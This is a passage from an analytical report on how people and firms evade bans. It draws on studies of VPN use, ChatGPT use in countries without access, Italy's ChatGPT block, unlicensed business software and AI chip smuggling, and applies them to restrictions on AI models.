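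Users could also switch to Facebook, which Ukrainians were joining "by the millions", according to a Kyiv Post headline. The ban's effect seems to have lasted. According to Euromaidan Press' *Two important results of Ukraine's ban of VKontakte Russian social network* (2019), analysts working for NATO later examined more than 300,000 Ukrainian profiles and found that the number of active users had fallen to about a third and that the remaining users had become more hostile to Ukraine. This is hard to reconcile with Golovchenko's result, but politics may have mattered little to how people reacted at first and more to who was still using VKontakte a year later.

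### Habit, substitutes and friction

These results look contradictory. Nearly half of the Beijing students ignored a free VPN, while millions of Instagram users rushed to get one. In Ukraine, the ban still worked even though nearly everyone got round it.

The figures conflict partly because the researchers counted different things. The Ukrainian figure of 90% includes anyone who logged in, while the Chinese figure of 53% compares the number of people who posted on an average day. Someone who kept using Instagram but posted half as often would count as half a user lost. If researchers had counted logins in China, they would probably have found that more than 53% still used Instagram.

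Habit explains much of the rest. The students had never relied on the blocked sites, whereas Instagram users suddenly lost access to their friends and photographs. Substitutes also mattered, since VKontakte users could move to Facebook, which offered nearly the same thing, but Instagram had no close Chinese equivalent. Friction was low in all three cases. Setting up a VPN takes effort once, which determines whether someone evades a ban at all, and the VPN then slows every visit, which determines how much they use the banned service.

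Suppose, with invented numbers, that reaching a forbidden AI model adds two minutes to each of a programmer's tasks. Compared with the permitted model, the forbidden one saves one minute on an easy task and twenty on a hard one, and nine tasks in ten are easy. The programmer will use the forbidden model only for the hard tasks. A survey would count the programmer as evading the ban, even though the ban would have prevented 90% of the use.

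This pattern is likely wherever the permitted model is good enough for routine work. The share of organisations that evade a ban could then stay high while the amount of forbidden use falls. A regulator who wanted to limit total use might count that as a success, but one who wanted to keep the model away from a few dangerous tasks would have achieved little, since organisations would still be using it for the hard tasks.

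### ChatGPT in countries where OpenAI does not offer it

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 but did not offer it in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. Users needed an internet address and a phone number from a permitted country to open an account. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) examined whether scientists in the excluded countries used it anyway. They looked for ChatGPT's style in the abstracts of preprints, which are papers posted online before a journal has reviewed them.

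To do this they built a classifier, a program that sorts texts into groups. They took thousands of abstracts written before ChatGPT existed and asked ChatGPT to polish each one, using instructions such as "Be concise". The classifier then learned to tell the originals from the polished versions. It used every word in an abstract, not just words such as "delve" and "intricate" that ChatGPT used unusually often. It combined four statistical methods, each of which estimated the probability that ChatGPT had been involved, and flagged an abstract if their average was above one half.

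On abstracts it was not trained on, the classifier was right 97% of the time in biology and medicine and 94% of the time on arXiv, a server mainly for physics, mathematics and computing. It wrongly flagged about 2% of human-written abstracts in biology and medicine and 4% on arXiv. Errors were no more common for authors in the excluded countries, which matters because some detectors mislabel the English of non-native speakers as machine writing.

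By August 2023 the classifier was flagging about 12.6% of preprints. Bao and colleagues report that use was "7.7% higher" in the countries without access, which must mean percentage points. The rate was 11.07% in countries with access, so a relative increase of 7.7% would put the excluded countries at about 12%. But China supplied over 80% of the preprints from excluded countries and had a rate of 22.29%, so their average would have been close to 18% even if nobody in the others had used ChatGPT. A gap of 7.7 points means that use was about 70% higher where OpenAI did not allow it.

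### Whether the ban on ChatGPT failed

Bao and colleagues conclude that the restrictions were ineffective in science. The restrictions did not prevent widespread use, but it is much less clear whether they reduced it, because nobody can observe how many Chinese scientists would have used ChatGPT if it had been lawful. If, hypothetically, 35% would have used it, then the ban stopped more than a third of them, even though use was still twice as high as in countries without a ban.

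Demand was probably higher in China, because scientists there usually have to publish in a foreign language and ChatGPT was especially good at polishing English. In an Elsevier survey of researchers and clinicians, reported by The Decoder, 39% of respondents in China used AI for work, compared with 30% in the United States, though the question covered all AI tools. Since China dominates the excluded group, the study mostly compares one country with the rest of the world. Anything else unusual about Chinese science could produce the same gap.

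To address this objection, the researchers repeated the comparison using only Asian countries where English is not an official language. Use was still higher in the countries without access, but only by 2.2 percentage points. This fairer comparison makes a large deterrent effect less likely but can't exclude one, because Chinese scientists may have wanted help with English more than South Korean scientists did, or may have had fewer other ways to get it.

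The mix of subjects could also matter. Liang et al. (2025) estimated that language models had modified text in up to 22% of computer science papers, but in no more than 9% of mathematics papers. Bao and colleagues adjusted for subject on arXiv, where the gap over the whole period was 2.2 points. In biology and medicine, where the gap was 7.9 points, they separated only computational fields from the rest.

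The gap also took time to appear. In the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, when it was the only well-known chatbot, use in the excluded countries did not differ significantly from use elsewhere. Sellers of accounts and foreign phone numbers may have needed those weeks to build up their trade. The later figures, which run to March 2024, are a less certain measure of ChatGPT use. The Chinese company Baidu opened its own chatbot, Ernie Bot, to the public at the end of August 2023, and a classifier trained on ChatGPT's style might also flag text from a lawful Chinese model. The 22% for August 2023 largely avoids this problem, because until then Baidu had admitted only a limited number of invited users.

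Polishing an abstract is also about the easiest forbidden use of ChatGPT. It takes one person a few minutes, and only one member of a ten-author team needs an account. The benefits that Bao and colleagues could measure were small. In biology and medicine, abstracts with signs of ChatGPT rose by about two percentiles in views and downloads, and the researchers found no significant change in citations or in the standing of the journals that published the papers. Authors may have benefited more from saving time, which the study did not measure. If they did not, many of them broke the ban for a very small benefit, which is unsurprising when breaking it takes so little effort.

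### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy's ban allows a cleaner comparison in one respect, because Italians had ChatGPT, lost it at the end of March 2023 and got it back four weeks later. The data protection authority objected to how OpenAI had collected personal data to train its models, and was investigating the company rather than its users. Guides to getting round the block appeared online immediately.

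David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, economists at Monash University, studied what happened to programmers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. Their first paper, which appeared while the ban was still in force, attracted attention for finding that Italian developers' output had halved. A second paper replaced it a year later and reached a very different conclusion.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* | Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* |
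|---|---|---|
| Programmers | Over 8,000 | Over 36,000 |
| Compared with | Austria and France | Austria, France and Spain |
| Main measure | Releases of finished software | Any productive activity on a given day, and the share of proposed edits that project owners accepted |
| Result | Releases down about 50% for two working days | No significant change in overall output; newer users did more |

The 50% fall in the first paper refers only to software releases by programmers who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. Italy had about 960 such programmers. On a normal day about 23 of them (2.4%) published a release, and the ban reduced this by around 12 a day. The margin of error allows for a fall of anything from a tenth to nine tenths. Kreitmeir and Raschky tested four measures on two groups of users, and only this one of the eight results for those two days was statistically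 significant.

In the second paper, which covered over four times as many programmers, Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant effect on overall output. Programmers who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later were about 10% more likely to be active in the two working days after the ban, and project owners accepted more of their work. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving less experienced programmers faulty code whose errors they could not easily spot, though they concede that ChatGPT may just have distracted them. The ban did reduce routine work, as the chance that a programmer closed an issue, which means marking a reported bug or request as dealt with, fell by about a third.

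The second paper is the better guide, and it gives little evidence that Italian programmers badly needed ChatGPT in the spring of 2023. They could still legally get help with code from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built with OpenAI's technology. Some may also have got round the ban so quickly that they lost nothing.

Many Italians tried to get around the ban on ChatGPT. On the first working day after it began, Google searches about VPNs rose by 52 points on a 0-to-100 scale, and the increase faded over the next three days. Use of Tor, a free network that hides where a user's traffic comes from, rose by roughly 9%, but only through its unlisted entry points, which are harder to block. These figures show that interest in evasion rose quickly, but not how many people reached ChatGPT, because people who search for a VPN may not subscribe to one and Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily data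 on VPN use.

### Early models and later conditions

All these results on ChatGPT concern early models. In early 2023, ordinary users in China had no lawful chatbot that came close, so those who obeyed the ban went without such a tool. By late 2026 the banned models were vastly better than in 2023, but Chinese scientists could also lawfully use models only about half a year behind. A Chinese biologist now has little reason to break a ban to get an abstract polished, but may have more reason than in 2023 to break one for a model that can plan and run a long analysis.

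Evasion has also become harder in some ways. In July 2024 OpenAI took further steps to block traffic from countries it does not serve. China has been shutting down VPNs since 2017. The share of its internet users who have one may have fallen from about 30% in 2018 to about 3% in 2022, although Batke and Edelson warn that such estimates rest on weak methods. Lantern, a foreign VPN provider, had more than 4 million monthly users in China in early 2023 and fewer than half a million two years later.

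Yet the relays for Claude and other American models multiplied in 2026. Ordinary demand for VPNs and demand for AI models may have diverged. Chinese apps have replaced most of what people once wanted from abroad, so a VPN is less worth the trouble, but American AI models still offer something many programmers cannot get at home. Some of Lantern's former customers have probably also moved to small black-market sellers, so its losses overstate the decline in evasion.

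### What individuals' choices reveal about firms

People evade a ban more readily when they have just lost something they used every day and nothing lawful replaces it, and these conditions matter for firms too. A company that has built its work around a model is like a keen Instagram user, while one that has never tried the model is more like the students in Beijing. The percentages do not carry over to firms, because firms face different costs and make decisions differently.

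Some of those differences make evasion easier for a firm. Each student had to install the VPN themselves, but a company's technical staff can set up access once for everyone. The Chinese government also approves certain tools that let businesses reach blocked foreign sites. A company with such a tool can cross the firewall lawfully, so it breaks only Anthropic's rules when it uses Claude.

Other differences make evading a ban harder for organisations. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many organisations forbid VPNs and Tor on their devices and networks, so Italians probably got round the ban mostly at home. Companies also leave records, such as invoices and network logs, and have lawyers whose job is to object to violations. Golovchenko found that people's political views made little difference to how they responded to a ban, but a compliance department may well affect how a firm responds.

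The scientists in the preprint study fall in between. They used ChatGPT for their jobs, and most of them presumably worked for a university or research institute, but nothing suggests that their employers arranged it or even knew. Their behaviour is therefore better evidence of what staff will do when nobody is checking than of what an organisation will decide to do. That evidence is still useful to a company that wants its employees to obey a ban.

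### Advantage, cost, penalty and share

None of these studies measured the advantage of the forbidden service as a share of the value of anyone's work. Before trying a VPN, Beijing students who had not bought one valued it at about $3 a month. Chinese scientists in early 2023 had no other chatbot, so the advantage of ChatGPT was that of having a chatbot at all. For Italian programmers, the advantage of ChatGPT was too small to show up in their overall output.

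Evasion cost between nothing and about $26 a month. It also took some time to set up and slowed the connection. Most Chinese users also had to find a seller, which has become harder since 2017.

The expected penalty was close to zero for nearly everyone. Ukrainians did not break the law by using a VPN. In China a user can in principle be heavily fined or jailed, but Batke and Edelson describe such punishments as extremely rare and rather arbitrary.

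The share that evaded a ban ranges from about a fifth to nine tenths, depending on the case and on what researchers counted. About a fifth of Chinese preprints showed signs of ChatGPT in August 2023. The other four fifths cannot all be counted as compliance, because most scientists in countries without a ban did not use ChatGPT for their abstracts either. At least 90% of VKontakte users near the Crimean border kept logging in. The share for Italy is unknown, and none of these figures describes firms.

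## Unlicensed software in businesses

A company that runs an unlicensed copy of Windows has the same program as a company that paid for it, so the capability gap is zero and the company saves only the licence fee. In the break-even formula, V × g is therefore zero, and the money saved (S) has to cover friction, the expected penalty and any reluctance to break rules.

For many firms S is small. *Software Management* (2018), a report by BSA, a trade group of software publishers, includes a calculation by the market research firm IDC for a company with $83 million in annual revenue. If the company cut the unlicensed share of its software from 24% to 19%, its profit would rise by 11%, or a little over half a million dollars, which is 29 times the cost of the extra licences. The profit figure is hard to believe, because few companies would pass up such a return. But the calculation implies that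 the extra licences would cost less than $20,000, and that licensing all the unlicensed software would cost about 0.1% of revenue. A company that uses unlicensed software to save so little must expect evasion to cost it even less, unless nobody there decided to break the rule.

### How BSA estimates unlicensed use

The last well-documented rates of unlicensed software by country are BSA's figures for 2017, which combine home and business computers. *The Nature and Incidence of Software Piracy* (Athey and Stern, 2015) counted unlicensed copies of one program, Windows 7, on real machines.

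| Country | All PC software, 2011 (BSA) | All PC software, 2017 (BSA) | Windows 7, 2011–2012 (Athey and Stern) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 21% | 16% | Under 3% |
| United States | 19% | 15% | Among the lowest |
| South Korea | 40% | 32% | 30–40% |
| Brazil | 53% | 46% | Nearly 60% |
| Russia | 63% | 62% | Nearly 60% |
| China | 77% | 66% | Nearly 60% |
| Georgia | 91% | 81% | Nearly 80% |
| All countries studied | 42% | 37% | About 25% |

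BSA estimates the number of unlicensed copies without observing any. According to BSA's *Methodology*, IDC surveys computer users to learn how many programs they install, then multiplies the average by the number of computers that received software that year to estimate the total number of copies. It divides software sales revenue by an average price to estimate the number of legal copies, and counts the rest as unlicensed.

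The estimated unlicensed rate is sensitive to the average price, which must account for free programs, bulk discounts and copies sold with new computers. Suppose users install 100 programs and sellers take in $3,000. At an average price of $50, 60 copies are legal and the unlicensed rate is 40%. If the true average is $40, 75 copies are legal and the rate is 25%.

BSA also campaigns for stronger copyright law, so critics distrust its choices. Geist (2009), in *BSA Admits Canadian Software Piracy Rates Estimated*, objected that BSA had announced a fall in Canada's rate from 33% to 32% although IDC had surveyed nobody in Canada that year. BSA replied that the rate came from a model with many inputs, and habits in countries with little piracy change too slowly to need a survey every year. This reasonably defends the general level, but not a one-point change. Critics quoted by Infojustice also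 attack BSA's estimates of the money involved, which assume that people who copy a program would otherwise have bought it, though many can't afford the price.

BSA also told Geist that, in IDC's view, "volume licensing errors" contribute to the rates in mature markets. A company that buys 200 licences and installs the program on 230 computers may have lost count. Carelessness rather than evasion probably explains some of the 15% in the United States.

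### Windows 7 on real machines

Athey and Stern were consulting researchers at Microsoft when they did the study, and Microsoft supplied the data. Computers enrolled in automatic updates checked their Windows licence about every 90 days. Each check sent Microsoft the product key (the code that activates Windows) and the computer's make, model and city. Athey and Stern used anonymous records from 10 million of these computers in 2011 and 2012.

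Athey and Stern looked for keys on computers where they could not be legal. For example, someone had leaked a key that Dell used for the computers it built. Millions of Dell owners had the key legally, but a computer from another manufacturer with that key was running a pirated copy. Athey and Stern counted a computer as pirated only if it failed every check, so they did not count anyone who later bought a licence. The true rate was probably higher than their 25%, since people with pirated copies have a reason to avoid Microsoft's updates.

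The study provides little evidence about large companies. These usually buy volume licences under individual contracts, and Athey and Stern left them out because they could not tell which uses broke a contract. The remaining computers belonged to households and smaller organisations, which the data do not separate. Piracy was much more common on computers from small manufacturers than on those from the leading twenty, and slightly more common on models that predate Windows 7 (29%) than on newer ones (22%).

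Piracy was more common in poor countries, but income may not be the reason. Before other factors were considered, a doubling of income per head was associated with a piracy rate about 10 percentage points lower. When Athey and Stern controlled for the quality of a country's institutions, its patents, interest rates and broadband, the difference shrank to about 2 points and was not statistically significant. Moscow and Sydney had almost the same income per head, yet the piracy rate was 56% in Moscow and 15% in Sydney. Beijing was slightly richer than Johannesburg, yet its piracy rate was more than twice as high.

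This seems to conflict with Karaganis's *Media Piracy in Emerging Economies*, which blames piracy on a lack of affordable legal copies. Athey and Stern could not fully separate the two explanations, because they had only 95 countries and those with good institutions were mostly rich. They also could not tell whether strong institutions make people expect punishment, which would raise p × L in the formula, or make them less willing to cheat, which would raise R.

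The effort and cost of getting a pirated copy also seem to have mattered. Pirates had to download a file of about 10 gigabytes, and a doubling of the price of broadband was associated with a piracy rate about 6 percentage points lower.

Finland, India and the United Kingdom each blocked the Pirate Bay, the largest source of pirated files, in 2011 or 2012, but the piracy rate did not fall meaningfully in any of them. Athey and Stern measured the rate each month among computers that appeared in the data for the first time, and compared each country with similar ones, such as France and Ireland for the United Kingdom. Other sites offered the same files, and a pirate needs such a site only once. By contrast, VKontakte's users in Ukraine had to get round that site's block at every visit, and they posted much less.

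### Price and punishment in the workplace

Peace, Galletta and Thong (2003), in *Software piracy in the workplace*, tested which considerations lead employees to copy software. They surveyed 201 working adults taking evening classes for a business degree at an American university. Of these, 59% had copied software illegally at some time and 52% did so at least once a year. Only 6.5% knew anyone who had been caught.

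In their model, the intention to copy software depends on a person's attitude to copying, what the people around them think of it, and how easily they believe they could do it. Attitude had the strongest effect, and it depended on the cost of the software and the certainty and severity of punishment. People who expected to be caught also felt less able to copy.

The survey supports the break-even formula's basic idea that people weigh the saving against the penalty. But it measured opinions and intentions at one moment, and people who already copy software may tell themselves that nobody gets caught. It also doesn't show at what price they would start to pay.

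### A price cut in China

In June 2008, the home and student edition of Microsoft Office cost 1,450 yuan in China. Microsoft halved the price, then cut it to 199 yuan ($29) in September, according to AFP's *Microsoft courts Chinese consumers with slashed software price* (2008). Sales reportedly rose by 800%, a third-hand figure that IT World Canada's *How come China gets MS Office for only $29?* took from a BusinessWeek article. IT World Canada also reported Microsoft's estimate that 95% of the copies of Office in China were illegal.

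If customers had been paying for one new copy in twenty, a ninefold increase would raise that to at most nine in twenty, because some buyers may not have had a pirated copy before. So even after an 86% price cut, more than half of users would have stayed with pirated copies. Microsoft evidently thought the approach worth extending. In December it announced that it would cut the price of Windows XP Home from 960 to 399 yuan (China Daily, *Microsoft slashing prices on Windows, Office*, 2008).

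Arora (2015), in *Comment on "The Nature and Incidence of Software Piracy"*, doubts that cheaper versions reduce piracy, because more than 70% of the pirated copies of Windows 7 were of Ultimate, the most expensive edition. But pirates pay nothing for any edition, so their choice of the best one reveals little about what they would pay for a basic one. If the sales figures for Office are roughly right, many people would pay a low price. Those buyers were mostly households and students, however, and businesses might respond differently.

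### New laws and raids

Hong Kong made it a crime for businesses to use unlicensed software on April 1, 2001. The Hong Kong government cited an unofficial estimate that about half of all business software there was pirated. The maximum penalty was HK$50,000 per copy and four years in prison, according to CMS Cameron McKenna's *Amendments To The Hong Kong Copyright Ordinance* (2001).

This severe law was rarely applied. *Commerce and Industry* records that customs officers detected seven cases of corporate piracy in one year and arrested 12 people. If only 10,000 businesses were using unlicensed software, each had a 0.07% chance of being detected that year. The expected fine was therefore at most HK$35 per copy, or less than five US dollars. A prison sentence is harder to express in money, but it was even less likely than detection.

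Six years after the law took effect, the International Intellectual Property Alliance, a coalition of copyright industries, complained in its *2007 Special 301* report that Hong Kong's piracy rate had not improved over the previous year. In 2003 Hong Kong had also legalised the import of genuine software bought more cheaply abroad, partly to help small firms afford to comply (Mondaq, 2003).

Russia's rate fell much further, from 87% around 2005 (Internet News, *Software Industry Shifts Piracy Strategy*) to 68% in 2008. BSA said this drop of 19 points in five years was the largest of any country (E-Commerce Times, *BSA’s $53B Global Piracy Tab Grossly Inflated, Argue Skeptics*). Police had begun a crackdown in 2007 and carried out more than 3,000 criminal raids in a single year (Expat.ru). Microsoft's evidence alone led to nearly 1,000 prosecutions in 2009 (Petosevic, *Twenty-Five Percent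 of Russian Software Outlets Sell Counterfeit Microsoft Programs*).

The raids probably contributed, but they can't explain the part of the fall that came before 2007. Progress also slowed while the crackdown continued. Russia's rate was 67% in 2009, according to *Less Unlicensed Software on Russian Computers, Report Says* (The Moscow Times, 2010), and still 62% in 2017. The police's choice of targets may be one reason. Campaign groups and journalists complained that officers seized their computers on the pretext of piracy even when the owners could prove they had licences. Raids deter piracy only if having a licence makes a raid less likely, so raiding licensed users weakens the reason to buy a licence.

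South Korea planned raids on 3,000 companies in 2001, according to a paper on the Hong Kong Legislative Council's website. The country's rate of unlicensed software fell from 50% in 1999 to 40% in 2011 and 32% in 2017, about one percentage point a year. BSA's worldwide rate also fell between 2011 and 2017, so South Korea's raids can't have caused the whole decline.

No known controlled study isolates how a price cut, a law or a series of raids affects piracy by businesses. The largest recorded drop in these cases was in Russia, where piracy fell 19 points over five years, but that figure includes households.

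### Size, informers and visible customers

Large firms can spread the fixed costs of evasion over more work, but they also employ more people who might report them. BSA encourages such reports. A reader of Geist's article linked to a 2007 Ars Technica story about a $1 million reward that BSA had announced for informers.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each employee uses one unlicensed copy, which saves the firm $200 a year. Each employee has a one in 1,000 chance of reporting the firm each year, and a reported firm pays $10,000 per copy. A firm with 10 employees saves $2,000 a year and has an expected penalty of about $1,000, so it gains from piracy. A firm with 100 employees saves $20,000, but its expected penalty is about $95,000. The larger firm saves ten times as much, but its expected penalty is almost a hundred times as large because both the fine and the chance of a report grow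 roughly tenfold.

Success can also make a firm more visible. *Aaugh rather than Arragh* (2013), a post on the economics blog Digitopoly, describes firms that use software without paying for it until they win an export contract. The licence fee is then a tiny share of their costs, and others can press them to pay. A Chinese company with large American customers might give up Claude under similar pressure, which a company that sells only in China would not face.

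IDC asked technology managers to name the main benefits of proper licensing. Lower security risks came first, at 54%, followed by lower legal risk at 43%. Only 19% chose less disruption from audits, in which a software publisher compares the copies a company runs with the licences it has bought. Managers may have overstated their concern for security because it is a more respectable motive than fear of being caught.

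### Updates and online checks

Unlicensed software can cost a firm money even if nobody catches it. *Small Businesses Neglect Risks of Pirated Software, Study Says* (Razumovskaya, 2011) describes an IDC study for Microsoft, which estimated that small and medium-sized Russian firms could lose up to $40,000 a year. BSA says that a company that installs an unlicensed program has a 29% chance of encountering malware, and that an infection can cost over $10,000 per computer. If every encounter infected one computer, the average loss would be $2,900 per program, far more than most licences cost. However, antivirus software probably prevents many of these infections, and BSA has an interest in making piracy look dangerous.

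Microsoft could have discouraged piracy by withholding updates, but it gave pirates security updates anyway, partly because infected computers endanger paying customers. Its only penalties were a black desktop background and a warning every 30 minutes, and websites explained how to remove both. Arora adds that a stricter system would sometimes punish legitimate users by mistake. *Software Licensing in the Cloud Age* (2013) notes that customers rejected an earlier form of protection, the dongle, a small device that must be plugged in before a program will run.

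Online checks alone did not stop piracy, since Athey and Stern found pirated copies of Windows in the records of such a check. Windows ran on the user's computer, where the user could alter it or enter a leaked key. A service that runs on the seller's servers is much harder to pirate, because the seller can refuse requests.

In March 2022, as Western software companies were leaving Russia, the authorities discussed suspending penalties for pirating software from countries that had imposed sanctions. Experts quoted in a Kommersant report, translated in *Russia to Legalize Software Piracy* (Mitchell, 2022), warned that this would not save access to the large share of software sold by subscription. Even without a legal penalty, Russian companies could lose a program that the seller was able to switch off.

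### Which lessons apply to AI models

An AI model served online resembles subscription software. A company can't copy Claude or alter its licence check, because the model never leaves the provider's servers, so the company has to use somebody else's access. Relays provide this through accounts, much as Windows pirates used leaked keys, twelve of which accounted for more than 90% of the piracy that Athey and Stern observed. Microsoft could not cancel the Dell key without harming millions of honest owners, but Anthropic can close one relay's accounts without affecting other customers. A relay's customer also depends on the relay for every request, whereas a Windows pirate evaded the check once.

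AI providers also have less reason than Microsoft to tolerate unpaid use. An extra pirated copy of Windows cost Microsoft almost nothing and might keep a user away from a competitor. CIO Insight's *Steal This Software* describes a 50-country analysis by Bin Gu and Vijay Mahajan, who found that eliminating piracy can lower publishers' profits where customers are very sensitive to price. But every answer from an AI model uses computing power, so an account opened with a stolen card costs the provider money.

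A downloaded model is closer to a pirated copy of Windows, but even harder to control. It runs without a product key or any contact with its developer. A software auditor can compare a company's installed programs with its invoices, but an open-weight model is usually free and so leaves no invoice. An inspector would have to search the company's machines for the model itself. Blocking a download site would probably achieve as little as blocking the Pirate Bay did, since a company needs only one copy.

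Informers can expose a firm that uses unlicensed software or a banned model. Small firms have fewer potential informers, so they are the most likely to evade a ban on downloaded models if they can afford the hardware.

### Advantage, cost, penalty and share

A business that uses unlicensed software saves the whole licence fee, but by IDC's figures this saving is about 0.1% of revenue for a mid-sized company with a quarter of its software unlicensed.

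A business can evade licensing with little more than a download and some trouble with activation. It also risks malware, but nobody independent of the software industry has estimated what that risk costs businesses.

The penalty for using unlicensed software can be severe, but firms are usually unlikely to face it. Hong Kong law allowed up to four years in prison, but authorities there detected seven corporate cases in a year. Russia prosecuted far more often, though the chance that any one firm would be prosecuted is unknown.

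The share of businesses that use unlicensed software is also unknown. BSA's rates, such as 15% for the United States and 66% for China in 2017, give the share of programs that are unlicensed, and they include home computers. If every company left a quarter of its programs unlicensed, the rate would be 25% even though all of them broke the rules.

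## AI chips smuggled or rented around export controls

Chinese buyers pay more for smuggled AI chips than the same chips cost abroad, whereas relays sell Claude at a discount and pirates get Windows for free. The premium on smuggled chips is therefore some of the best evidence of what companies will pay for a forbidden AI product. Developers need chips to train and run models, and US export controls push Chinese companies towards weaker domestic chips, much as Anthropic's ban pushes them towards weaker models.

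### What the controls forbid

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Most of the chips come from the American company Nvidia. By late 2026 the rules barred Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell (which includes the B200 and B300) and Rubin, according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026).

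In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to judge applications to export the older H200 case by case instead of presuming refusal, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains. But Beijing was reportedly hesitant to buy H200s, and in September Nvidia was sending China only small shipments, as Fadilpasic (2026) reported in *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch*.

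The controls also apply to Chinese companies' purchases outside China. In May 2026 BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, stated that exporters need a licence to supply the chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips will go. BIS says this requirement dates from 2023. But the Trump administration had stopped enforcing a broader rule on chip exports a year before the statement, and Quartz (2026) describes concern that Chinese firms then bought Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. Any subsidiary that did so before the May 2026 statement may have believed it was obeying the law.

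Smuggling usually starts with a lawful purchase. Brokers buy servers in another country and send them on to China, according to a summary of a South China Morning Post report (方, 2026, *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*). Chinese law does not forbid selling the chips once they arrive, so sellers can advertise them fairly openly.

### How many chips reach China

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers combine a few observations with a lot of guesswork. In a 2023 report, the best guess of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) was that only hundreds or perhaps a few thousand controlled chips would enter China that year. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled there in 2024, with a median of about 140,000.

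Grunewald and Fist multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sold. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses a version of the same method. It assumes 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Typical values of 75 sellers and 1,600 chips per seller give 120,000 chips. Epoch AI then adds about a fifth for chips that bypass these sellers.

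Epoch AI made a second estimate, based on chips that disappeared from lawful channels. The cases alleged by prosecutors and journalists totalled nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents (the computing power of that many Nvidia H100 chips) by the end of 2025. Epoch AI reduced this figure because some allegations may be false, then scaled it up because most smuggling probably stays hidden. The two methods gave medians of 700,000 and 530,000, and combining them gave a median of 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The combined median is about a third of China's AI computing power.

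| Estimate | Chips in 2024 | Chips in 2025 | Total in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 | Not estimated | Not estimated |
| ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology | Based on CNAS | 216,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 280,000 | 663,000 |

These estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's assumptions for one of its two methods. The result also depends heavily on what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI's central assumption is about a quarter, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. The same proven cases would imply a total eight times as large at 10% as at 80%.

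### What smuggled chips cost

Gray-market prices rose steeply during 2026.

| Date | Product | Gray-market price | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–2025 | H100-class chips, three large deals | $48,000 to $52,000 per chip | $25,000 to $37,500 from the maker, in two of the deals |
| December 2025 | B300 server with eight chips | 4 million yuan (about $560,000) | Official price unknown |
| June 2026 | A100 server, five years old | Up to $82,000 | About three times the earlier price |
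| December 2026 | B300 server with eight chips | $3 million | About $504,000 a year to rent eight B300s in the US |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Epoch AI's list of cases and imply premiums of 28% and 106%. Much of that gap comes from differences in the official prices, since buyers paid nearly the same per chip in all three deals. Epoch AI gives a general range of 50% to 100% for the premium.

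Chinese dealers told the Financial Times that black-market prices had more than doubled in the six months to June 2026. TechNews 科技新報's *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026) summarises that report and gives the starting price of the B300 server. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) links a threefold rise in the price of the A100, an older chip, to a crackdown on smuggling and a customs freeze. The A100 had not improved, so its price must have risen because buyers could not get enough of other chips.

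The $3 million price for a B300 server is harder to trust. A reseller in Shenzhen told the South China Morning Post that B300 servers were already out of stock, so few buyers may have paid it. The official price was probably below $560,000 in December 2025, since smugglers are unlikely to have sold servers at a loss then. Unless Nvidia has raised its price a great deal since, $3 million would be more than five times the official price.

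### From a premium to a minimum advantage

A company that buys a smuggled chip must expect to gain at least as much from it as from spending the money lawfully. The best lawful alternative is often a Chinese chip. CNAS lists three reasons to prefer Nvidia's chips: they perform better, are available in larger numbers, and have more mature software.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Chinese lab's work is worth $100 million a year. The Nvidia servers it wants would cost $10 million a year abroad but $20 million on the gray market, a premium of 100%. It could lawfully buy Chinese servers for $12 million. If it chooses the smuggled servers, it pays $8 million more than it would for the Chinese ones, so it must expect them to make its work at least 8% more valuable. In the break-even formula, S is minus $8 million and V is $100 million. The lab may also worry about repairs or publicity, which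 would raise the minimum above 8%.

A lab can pay a 100% premium for a smuggled chip without thinking the chip is twice as good. Hardware is only part of what the lab's work is worth, and the lab compares the smuggled price with the price of the Chinese servers it could buy instead, rather than with a foreign price it cannot get.

If the price of the smuggled servers later rises to $30 million, the extra cost becomes $18 million. A lab that still buys them must expect a gain of at least 18%. One that switches to Chinese servers instead probably expected a gain between 8% and 18%, if nothing else changed.

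The premium also has to cover the smuggler's costs, including brokers, shipping, seized goods and the risk of prison. If many smugglers compete, the premium falls towards these costs, even if buyers would have paid far more. The 50% to 100% premiums common in 2024 and 2025 may therefore mostly reflect the cost of smuggling. When customs officers cut supply, the price rises until only the buyers willing to pay the most are left. The premium is then a better guide to what the chips are worth to them. Prices in 2026 are probably closer to this second case.

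### Who smuggles chips, and what they risk

The largest prosecution involves Supermicro, an American server maker. The Justice Department indicted several of its employees and arrested an executive. It alleges that they sent $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company that was passing servers on to China. According to the indictment, $510 million worth of servers reached China in April and May 2025. In another case, Hao Global reached a plea deal over a scheme in which 1,776 H100s are thought to have reached China. Epoch AI's list of cases also includes a college student with six chips.

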